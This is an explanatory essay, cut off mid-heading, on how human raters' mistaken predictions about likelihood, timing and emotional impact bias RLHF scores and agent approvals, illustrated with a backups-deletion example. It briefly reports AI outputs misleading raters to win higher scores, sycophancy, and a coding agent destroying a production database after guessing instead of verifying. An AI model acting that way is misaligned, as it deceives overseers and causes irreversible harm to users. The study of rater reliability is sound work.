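# Systematic errors when human raters judge AI actions by imagined consequences

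## What a rater has to imagine when scoring an action

Developers train AI systems partly on scores people give to the systems' answers and actions. Companies that offer AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as editing files or placing orders) also ask users to approve or refuse individual steps. Anyone who gives such a score is a rater, whether the action affects them or a company pays them to judge it for someone else.

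Raters very often have to score an action before it has had any consequences. They mark investment advice as good, or allow a command to run, based on what they expect to happen. If that expectation is wrong, the score is wrong too. If most raters' expectations are wrong in the same direction, their scores will have a systematic error, or bias, in that direction, and so will any system trained on them.

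Evidence about such errors comes from experiments on people in general, studies of people rating AI, and studies in which another AI model did the rating, but these do not carry equal weight. An experiment on hospital patients or shoppers can give a designer reason to look for an error in a rating scheme, but it cannot show that the error exists there.

### From scores to a trained model

Raters' scores shape an AI's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the AI to produce what raters score highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network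 that assigns a number to any piece of behaviour. A learning algorithm then adjusted the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the total of these numbers. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for it to imitate, then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A reward model fitted to those rankings supplied the scores for the last round of training, which used no human labels. The reward model can therefore extend a rater's mistake about one answer to every similar answer.

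The usual link between a choice and a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey of the field. If two responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds of being chosen, and a reward lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. The final training step maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, because without it, the policy tends to drift toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

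Raters most often compare answers, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes ratings of single answers on a one-to-five scale and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. Developers use the same kinds of judgment to evaluate finished systems. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, measured success mainly by how often their labelers preferred the new model's outputs to a baseline's.

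Approving or rejecting an action is also a way of scoring it, with only two possible values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, and how Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a user approve a proposed action or take it over and change it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that the approval prompt usually shows only the next step. The reviewer therefore has to work out its consequences.

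It is hard to tell from the outside how much of that work people do. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so 97% may be close to the right approval rate, and the figure alone doesn't show whether users predicted the consequences well or didn't predict them at all.

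### Foresight and hindsight labels

A foresight label is a score that a rater gives before seeing an action's consequences, and a hindsight label is a score given after seeing them, whether real or simulated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) centers on this contrast, mostly in experiments with shopping assistants. For example, a customer gives a foresight label when they rate the conversation as it ends, and a hindsight label when they rate it again after learning whether the television has the 8K resolution they needed.

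Liang and colleagues define the value behind a foresight label as the utility expected under the rater's own beliefs:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[\,EU(s)\,]$$

Here b is the rater's belief about the state of the world, and EU(s) is the expected utility if the true state is s. The belief forms during the interaction, so the AI's own output can shape it. A false but cheerful product description raises the score without improving the purchase, and a paid evaluator is as open to this as a customer. (The remedy they propose, simulated hindsight, shows raters model-generated consequences before asking for the score.)

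The definition attributes all of the rater's error to beliefs about the world. It makes the strong assumption that the rater knows what each outcome would be worth, and it does not treat the AI's later behaviour separately. Anyone checking a rating scheme needs to distinguish these sources of error.

### Four predictions and one example

To score an action by its consequences, a rater has to predict:

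1. what may follow from it;
2. how likely each of those outcomes is;
3. how much each will matter to the people it affects;
4. what the AI itself will do next.

The standard way to combine them is an expected value, the sum of probability times value over the possible outcomes:

$$V = \sum_i p_i \, v_i$$

The sum includes only the outcomes the rater imagines. For each one, the rater judges how likely it is, which gives p, and how much it matters, which gives v. The AI's next move has no term of its own because it affects the sum by changing the other quantities.

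Suppose an agent that manages a company's files proposes deleting some old backups. Freeing the space is worth 1 unit. If somebody later needs one of the deleted files, the company loses 50 units, and the true chance of that is 1%. The company gains the space either way, so the expected value of deleting the backups is 1 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.5, and the agent should go ahead. If the chance were above 2%, the deletion would not be worthwhile.

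| The rater's picture | Chance of needing a file | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1% | 50 | +0.5 |
| Puts the chance too high | 4% | 50 | −1 |
| Feels the loss as twice its size | 1% | 100 | 0 |
| Overlooks the possible loss | not considered | not considered | +1 |
| Accurate, and the agent checks first | 0.2% | 50 | +0.9 |

Overestimating the chance of a loss by three percentage points is enough to make a good action look bad. Errors about the chance of the loss and its importance also multiply, so a rater who puts the chance at 4% and the loss at 100 arrives at −3. The errors can also cancel. A rater who halves the chance and doubles the loss gets the correct score of +0.5 from two wrong predictions, but will get the next case wrong if the errors don't cancel there. A rater who overlooks the loss gives +1, which is higher than the accurate score, and the oversight can't be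 detected from the score alone.

The last row shows why the list includes the AI's own conduct. If the agent first checks whether anyone still depends on the files, and the check lowers the chance of trouble to 0.2%, the value rises to +0.9. The request on the screen, "delete old backups", may read the same with or without the check. A rater who assumes a check that never happens will score an action worth +0.5 at +0.9.

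A rater who scores this action in hindsight doesn't have to predict its consequences, but the score then depends on how that one case happened to turn out. The rater gives +1 after learning that nobody needed the files, and −49 after learning that somebody did. Neither score matches the average over many such deletions, which is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 49 = +0.5.

The numbers are invented, but a similar and much worse incident has happened. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command destroyed both. Anyone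 who pictured the backups as a separate, safe copy would have left their loss out of the calculation. The agent later said it had guessed instead of verifying, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table.

### Why more raters do not remove a shared error

A common response to unreliable scores is to collect more of them. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Write one rater's score as the true value V, plus an error b that all raters share, plus a random error that belongs to that rater and that occasion. When n independent raters score the same action, the average has a typical random error of

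$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the typical random error of a single rater. The shared error b appears in the average at full size, whatever n is.

If individual scores in the backups example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, averages of four raters have a standard deviation of 1, and averages of a hundred have one of 0.2. If the raters are right on average, a single rater correctly scores the deletion as positive about 60% of the time, and a panel of a hundred does so more than 99% of the time. But if every rater puts the chance of needing a file at 4%, the centre of the scores moves to −1. A single rater then still gives a positive score about 31% of the time, by luck, while averaging a hundred raters makes the wrong, negative score almost certain.

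Reward models trained on these judgments reproduce the error. If the alternative is to leave the backups alone, at a value of 0, then by the Bradley–Terry formula raters with accurate beliefs would choose deletion 62% of the time, and raters who put the chance at 4% would choose it 27% of the time. Collecting more comparisons only measures the 27% more precisely, so the fitted reward for deletion converges on −1. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This keeps random mistakes from distorting the fit, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share.

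For the same reason, agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. The labelers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of that data, agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred the trained models at about the same rate as the first group. This is good evidence that the models had not merely learned the first group's particular preferences. But both groups came from the same vendors and judged text before anyone had acted on it, so a forecasting error they shared would not show up in these figures.

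Raters' scores can differ widely from users' own. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read transcripts of people using an assistant for recipes and do-it-yourself jobs, and rated each from the user's perspective. When ratings were reduced to positive or negative, agreement was 80% among the annotators but only 61% between annotators and users. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.59 and 0.22. The researchers attributed the difference to the annotators' stricter standards. The annotators were not forecasting, but as with a shared forecasting error, adding more annotators with the same standards would not have corrected the strict scores.

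Some consistent errors are specific to one rater. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that some annotators were consistently harsher than others, so much so that differences between annotators outweighed differences between dialogues. This kind of harshness is fairly easy to correct. It averages out over a mixed panel, and a statistical model can subtract it. Asking raters to compare two options also removes it, because a rater who is harsh on everything marks both down equally. But a comparison doesn't remove a rater's exaggerated fear of deleting files if only one of the options involves deleting them.

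### The affected user and the third-party rater

The loss of 50 in the example is specific to one company. An employee there may know whether the old files are drafts or the accounts for an open tax audit. A paid rater has to imagine that person's circumstances before judging what an outcome would mean for them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors, most of them English-speaking, did not represent the full range of people the models affect.

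In medicine, people have long had to predict what someone else would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would accept in hypothetical emergencies, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were either next of kin or people the patients had chosen. Across 2,595 pairs, they were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, a crude rule based on what most Americans say they want was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

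*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, reports similar figures, with a median agreement of 71% and a range across studies of 33% to 100%. The two reviews differ on whether discussion helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from earlier discussion of the patient's wishes. The dementia review includes one study in which such discussion was associated with markedly better predictions, and another in which surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient talk about their values. This evidence is too mixed to show whether a paragraph about the user would correct a paid rater's predictions.

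People are poor at judging a stranger's feelings even when those feelings already exist. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had other people and AI models label the same posts. Their agreement with the writers ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than those who didn't, and AI models did better than both groups for most emotions. Rating an AI's action is harder, because raters have to estimate a reaction that nobody has had yet.

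The direction of the resulting error may depend on who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading AI models and had another AI model score its safety by the likelihood and severity of harm. Without a user profile, the advice scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe". When the judge was also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same advice scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, the score given without a profile was, if anything, slightly too harsh. This pattern is consistent with the judge scoring the advice as if for an average person. However, the researchers did not validate the AI judge's scores against human ratings, so the result only suggests an error to check for in human raters.

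Asking the affected user avoids this guesswork but introduces other errors. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). Users also know only their present circumstances firsthand, so they have to predict how they will feel once the files are gone, just as the paid rater does.

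## Predicting what will happen: errors in likelihood and time

A rater deciding whether an agent should delete old backups seldom has figures on how earlier deletions turned out. More often, the rater pictures a consequence, perhaps an accountant hunting for a missing file next spring, and judges its likelihood by how easy it is to picture. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes it as judging an outcome by how easily and how often one can construct scenarios that lead to it. The related availability heuristic relies on how easily examples come to mind.

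Both shortcuts usually work, because common events tend to be easier to picture than rare ones. They fail when something other than frequency makes an event easy to picture, such as a recent news story or the wording of the question.

### Picturing an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but it did not change their predictions of the team's season record. In both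 experiments, some participants also had to explain the imagined event, but their predictions did not differ from those of participants who only imagined it.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of work from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that imagining a disease with easily pictured symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, imagining them made the disease seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe, so imagining an outcome can affect decisions as well as stated probabilities.

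Some of the harms an AI agent can do are much easier to picture than others. A missing file is easier to imagine than an access permission that the agent leaves open and a stranger exploits eight months later. If the laboratory results carry over, telling raters to "imagine the consequences" would raise their estimates of how likely the easily pictured harms are and might lower their estimates for the others, whatever the true rates are.

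*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, proposes a reason why imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. That assumption shapes how they search for and interpret evidence, so the alternatives come to seem less likely. On this view, any task that treats a possibility as true will raise confidence in it. The question "What would happen if somebody needed one of these files?" on a rating form sets such a task, even though it sounds neutral.

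### A detailed story can seem likelier than its ending

A story with more steps in it is easier to picture, but it cannot be more probable. If A and B are two events, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, they described a woman named Linda as outspoken, a philosophy graduate and concerned with social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

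Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on forecasts are closer to what a rater does. In 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman then asked similar questions of 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

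Each of these forecasters saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction. A rater also usually sees only one description of an action.

Misunderstanding the word "probable" or "and" does not seem to explain the error, because people also made it in a bet that used neither word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose turned up in 20 rolls. The sequence red-green-red-red-red is part of green-red-green-red-red-red, so it must come up at least as often. Even so, 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the longer sequence, which contains a more typical share of greens. The error was less common when the comparison was explicit. When the researchers showed 88 other students an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument. A similar argument was much less effective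 in the Linda problem, so clear explanations may help less when people are judging a character or a story than when they are betting on a die.

Causal links between events make people more likely to mistakenly judge the events together more probable than one of them alone. Of 115 undergraduates, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack *and* be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man, 29% made the error.

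An AI agent often explains its plan as a causal chain. For example, deleting the backups will free enough space for the nightly job to finish, so the reports will go out on time. If a plan has five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds about 77% of the time. A rater who judges the plan by how coherent it sounds may estimate a chance closer to 95%. A well-told account of a failure could likewise make an unlikely hazard seem likely.

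### Listing the ways something can go wrong

Many rating forms break a risk into parts, for example by asking separately about data loss, privacy and cost. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, predicts how this will change the answers. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a "support", the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

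$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where s is support. The theory adds that a general description usually has less support than the sum of its parts. "Somebody will need a deleted file" therefore seems less likely than the total for "an auditor will need one", "a lawyer will need one" and so on. Psychologists call listing the parts "unpacking".

Suppose one of four outcomes must occur and the evidence supports them equally, so each has a true probability of 25%. Someone judging the first outcome compares it with "something else", and gives that alternative only half the support the other three outcomes would get if considered separately. They therefore judge its probability to be 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. If they judge each outcome this way, their four estimates add up to 160%.

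People's probability estimates for competing outcomes can add up to more than 100%. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 expert physicians the case of a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found that a single person's estimates can also total more than 100%. They asked 115 people how likely a social science student was to major in each of four subjects, given one course the student had taken. Only 7 gave estimates that totalled 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course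 fitted all four subjects, as statistics does, than when it fitted none of them well. Evidence that fits every possibility can therefore raise all the estimates at once.

Redelmeier and colleagues also tested how naming possibilities on a form changes the probability people give them. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. One group gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50%. The other group's form named three more diagnoses, and those three plus "none of the above" received a total of 69%. The longer list also lowered the average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both forms, from 31% to 16%. In a separate case, 148 medical students decided whether to order a head scan. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% ordered one, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more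 serious possibilities.

The same problem arises with fault trees, diagrams engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied these diagrams in *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978). In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) report that when somebody removes branches from a tree, people do not move all of the missing probability to the "all other" branch. An "other risks" box on a rating form is therefore a poor safeguard against hazards the designer forgot.

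Later experiments found exceptions. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied which examples of a category they listed. Listing typical examples did not change the judged probability of the whole category, while listing atypical ones lowered it. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which added detail could make an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They argue that a complicated description takes more effort to process, and that people take this effort as a sign that the event is improbable.

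A designer therefore can't assume that a longer list of hazards will make raters more cautious. If it does, the added caution helps only where their estimates were too low. In the backups example, raters asked separately about an audit, a lawsuit and a server failure might give each a 1.5% chance. These add up to 4.5%, well above the 2% at which deletion stops being worthwhile, when the true figure for all causes together is 1%. A single yes-or-no question is less likely to inflate the estimate in this way. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of students for the chance that the heart-attack patient would survive his stay in hospital and another group for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly the 100% they should.

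### How long a task will take

Raters also have to predict how long things will take whenever delay does harm. An agent's plan may be sound but finish after the deadline, and an error that takes a day to repair is worse than one that takes ten minutes.

The best-known error here is the planning fallacy, which *Backward planning* defines as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer in the past. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, which was still too short. In related work, the same researchers asked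 students for a date by which they were 99% sure to complete a project, and 45% met it.

Buehler and colleagues traced the error to their participants' focus on a scenario in which the plan worked. Participants paid little attention to their own past experience, and when they did recall earlier delays, they explained them in ways that made them seem irrelevant to the new task. *On the psychology of self-prediction* describes this as an inside approach, in which people build a mental model of the particular event. In an outside approach, they would start from relevant past cases.

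People's tendency to underestimate completion times has been found for their own tasks, so it does not show that raters will be too optimistic about an AI's plans. Buehler and colleagues found that people did not underestimate how long *other* people would take, and in later reviews they describe outside observers as pessimists who tend to overestimate completion times.

A paid rater of an AI's plan is an observer with no stake in the job, which suggests pessimism. A user who asked for the work and wants it done is more like the students predicting when they would finish their theses. Both usually read the agent's step-by-step plan before they score it, which could make them more optimistic, because imagining a plan working misled the students. Raters may also start from the time a person would need, and so overestimate how long an agent needs for fast, routine steps. The best guess is that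 users who have read a plan lean towards optimism and paid raters who see only the task lean towards pessimism, but the experiments on human tasks establish neither. A developer can test this fairly easily because agents' run times are logged. Raters predict the duration of a sample of runs, some with the plan on the screen and some without, and the developer compares their predictions with the recorded times.

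### Corrections that researchers have measured

The simplest correction is to make people think of a reason why they might be wrong. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, on which people are typically overconfident. When they say they are 90% sure, they are right only about 75% of the time. In the main test, 200 volunteers first answered some questions in the ordinary way. For the rest, they chose an answer and wrote down one or two reasons before stating their confidence. One group wrote a reason for their answer, another a reason against it, and a third one of each.

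Only the group that wrote reasons against their answers became significantly better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to how often they were right. Writing supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. The third group, which gave one reason on each side, improved only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Their reasons against were often mere qualifications of their reasons for, so a form that asks for one of each may help little. Some people also found it hard to argue against themselves, and 11 of the 66 asked to do so wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Even among those who followed the instructions, average confidence and accuracy changed only slightly.

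Hirt and Markman tested a broader version of the technique, in which the alternative need not be the exact opposite. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including their answers to a test of risk-taking. They had balanced the answers so that risk-taking and success were unrelated. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others explained why they might make worse ones, and others did arithmetic. Finally, all the students rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant none.

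| What the students explained | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 |
| Two different possibilities, in any combination | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining one possibility moved the judgment by about two points, and explaining a second moved it back. The second explanation worked equally well whether the second possibility was the opposite of the first or "no relationship". In a later experiment, Hirt and Markman found that this correction depended on how plausible the alternative seemed, so a far-fetched alternative on a rating form may do little.

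The table also shows a limit of the technique. The students' evidence supported an answer of 7, but those who had explained nothing averaged 8.2, perhaps because they already believed that boldness helps in firefighting. Explaining two possibilities removed the bias that the experiment had created, but it only returned students to that starting point, no nearer to 7.

The same research suggests caution with the premortem, a planning exercise in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The exercise helps people find causes of failure that nobody has mentioned. But it also has them explain a single outcome, and that kind of task shifted the firefighter judgments two points in one direction. A rater who has just written a convincing account of a disaster will probably overestimate its likelihood, or at least correct an optimistic estimate by more than the facts justify.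 It seems safer to use premortems to list hazards and to estimate the probabilities some other way.

Another way is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes are known. *Planning Fallacy*, a widely read online essay, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the present one, and calls this "a fairly reliable way to fix the planning fallacy". This is sensible advice for time estimates, but Buehler's students had relevant past experience and talked themselves out of using it. Telling raters to think of similar cases may fail for the same reason. The form should therefore state the past rate and make the rater start from it. *Planning for the planning fallacy* (2012) applies a similar principle to business projects by combining statistics from many earlier projects with people's judgment of the current one.

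Someone has to choose the reference class for an agent's actions, and "all deletions", "deletions of backups" and "deletions by this version of the agent" may have quite different failure rates. If the records cover only actions that people approved, they also leave out the ones that looked dangerous enough to refuse, so the recorded rate will be too low for the full range of actions the agent proposes.

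Training can also help, though its benefits may be narrow. Koriat and colleagues describe a programme in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, even when people answered in the same format. This suggests giving raters a short course based on the kind of action they will score, rather than a general course in probability or a quiz on unrelated topics.

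### Rewriting the question in the backups example

Two of these corrections are easy to apply to the backups, where a gain of 1 unit is weighed against a 1% chance of losing 50 units. The responses below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose the original form reads, "Think about what could happen if the agent deletes these backups. Should it go ahead?" One rater vividly pictures the missing file and puts the chance of that loss at 4%, while another never thinks of it.

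A version with a reference class would read: "In 10 of the last 1,000 deletions of backups like these, somebody later needed a file. Starting from that rate, how likely is it that somebody will need a file here, and should the agent go ahead?" A version that asks raters to consider the opposite would read: "Choose approve or refuse. Before you submit, write down the best reason your choice could be wrong. Then say how likely it is that somebody will need a file."

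| Rater's first view | New question | Chance after rethinking | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of loss | Reference class, fully accepted | 1% | −1 | +0.5 |
| 4% chance of loss | Reference class, accepted halfway | 2.5% | −1 | −0.25 |
| 4% chance of loss | Reason against refusing | 1.5% | −1 | +0.25 |
| Loss overlooked | Reason against approving | 1% | +1 | +0.5 |
| Loss overlooked | Reason against approving | 4% | +1 | −1 |

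Because deletion stops being worthwhile at 2%, the worried rater must move more than two-thirds of the way from 4% to the recorded rate to change the answer. Moving halfway improves the estimate but leaves the decision wrong. The question about opposing reasons moves the two raters' estimates in different directions, which helps when a designer doesn't know which error is more common, but it doesn't give the raters a number to use. In the last row, the rater who had overlooked the loss thinks of it, overestimates it, and replaces a correct approval with a mistaken refusal.

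The reference class provides a usable estimate if the records are long enough. With 10 losses in 1,000 deletions, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, entirely below the 2% threshold. With 1 loss in 100, the observed rate is the same, but the interval extends above 5%. Even with no losses in 100 deletions, the true rate could still be almost 3%. For rare and very harmful failures, a short record without losses is not enough evidence that an action is safe enough to approve.

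## Predicting how much the outcome will matter to people

A rater who correctly estimates the probability of losing a file can still misjudge how much the loss will matter. An error in this value, v, distorts the expected value as much as an error in the probability, p.

Affective forecasting means predicting how an event will make oneself or others feel. Feelings are only part of how much an outcome matters (v). A manager's anger over a missing tax record may fade within a month, but the fine will stay the same. Research on feelings therefore gives no reason to discount a financial or legal loss.

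Psychologists have mostly studied forecasts about events such as breakups, elections, exam grades and illnesses. Their experiments did not ask anyone to rate an AI's action. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues compared customers' satisfaction before and after the outcome, but it was designed to study mistaken beliefs about products, not about feelings.

### Overestimating the impact of events

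The best-known error is impact bias, which is overestimating how strong or lasting the feelings after an event will be. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) compared how happy people predicted they would be in general after an event with how happy people reported being after it, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Event | Predicted | Reported | Time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic breakup | 3.9 | 5.4 | Within two months |
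| New relationship | 5.8 | 5.9 | Within six months |
| University refuses tenure | 3.4 | 4.7 | Within five years |
| University grants tenure | 5.9 | 5.2 | Within five years |
| Preferred candidate loses | 4.1 | 5.3 | One month later |
| Preferred candidate wins | 4.9 | 4.4 | One month later |

The breakup and tenure figures compare one group's predictions with another group's reports. For breakups, 194 students who had never been through one made the predictions, and 36 who had recently been through one gave the reports. The students who had avoided breakups may have been those who would take one hardest. Only 7 of the academics had been refused tenure in the previous five years. In the election study, the researchers questioned voters at a Texas polling station in 1994 and telephoned the same people a month later, but reached only 25 of the original 57.

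Each comparison is weak on its own, but all three suggest that people overestimate how unhappy a bad event will leave them. The error was much smaller for good events, and the apparent error among voters whose candidate won was not statistically significant. The error also disappeared over longer periods, as the academics predicted their happiness six to ten years after the decision about right. If raters make the same error, they will exaggerate a user's distress more than the user's pleasure, and so reject some worthwhile actions.

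### Neglecting adaptation and everything else in life

People mispredict how much an outcome will matter to them partly because they fail to foresee how well they will adapt. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for habits, such as rationalising and finding excuses, that make bad events easier to bear. Before George W. Bush was elected governor of Texas, voters on the losing side rated him 2.9 out of 7 as a future governor and did not expect to change their minds. A month after the election, before he had taken office, they rated him 3.6.

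In a later experiment, some students received an unflattering personality assessment, and others predicted how they would feel if they received one. The assessment came from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. The students making predictions expected to feel equally bad either way, even though a computer's assessment should be easier to dismiss. Similarly, a rater may vividly picture a user's first day without a deleted feature and overlook the workaround the user will have found by the second week.

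A second cause is focalism, the tendency to concentrate on one event and forget that others will compete for attention. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) studied it with college football fans. When they asked fans what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the game.

They also tested a way to correct the error. About two months before a game, 27 fans predicted how happy they would be after a win or a loss. Before predicting, some filled in a "diary" for a day shortly after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on ten ordinary activities and what they would be doing in each hour. The team won, and the fans reported their happiness the next day. Fans who did not fill in the diary predicted a rise of 1.4 points above their usual level on a nine-point scale, but were 0.1 below it. Fans who filled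 it in predicted a rise of 0.1 and were 0.5 below their usual level.

The diary reduced the gap from about 1.6 points to 0.6. With so few people, this reduction was only marginally significant, but a larger experiment with 88 students also found that the diary made predictions more moderate. An hour-by-hour diary is impractical for a rater with hundreds of actions to score. A shorter question, such as "What else will this user be dealing with that week?", uses the same idea but would need its own test.

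### Projecting a present state onto the future

People also tend to assume that they will want later what they want now. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin express this as

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s')$$

Here c is an outcome, s is the person's state when it arrives, and s′ is their state when they predict its value. The prediction is a mixture of the outcome's true future value and the value it would have now. If α is 0, the prediction is accurate, and if α is 1, the person ignores the change of state entirely.

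Read and van Leeuwen demonstrated the effect in *Predicting Hunger* (1998), in which office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Some would receive it at a time of day when people are usually hungry. Of these, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who had recently eaten. The experiment measured choices rather than feelings, but both the hungry and the recently fed workers were choosing for the same future conditions.

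Projection can make a rater underestimate harm. Suppose being locked out of an account does a user 10 units of harm the night before a deadline, but would do 2 on a quiet afternoon. A calm rater with an α of 0.5 would predict 6. Impact bias has the opposite effect, so a designer can't assume raters will always exaggerate harm.

### How much of the error comes from the question

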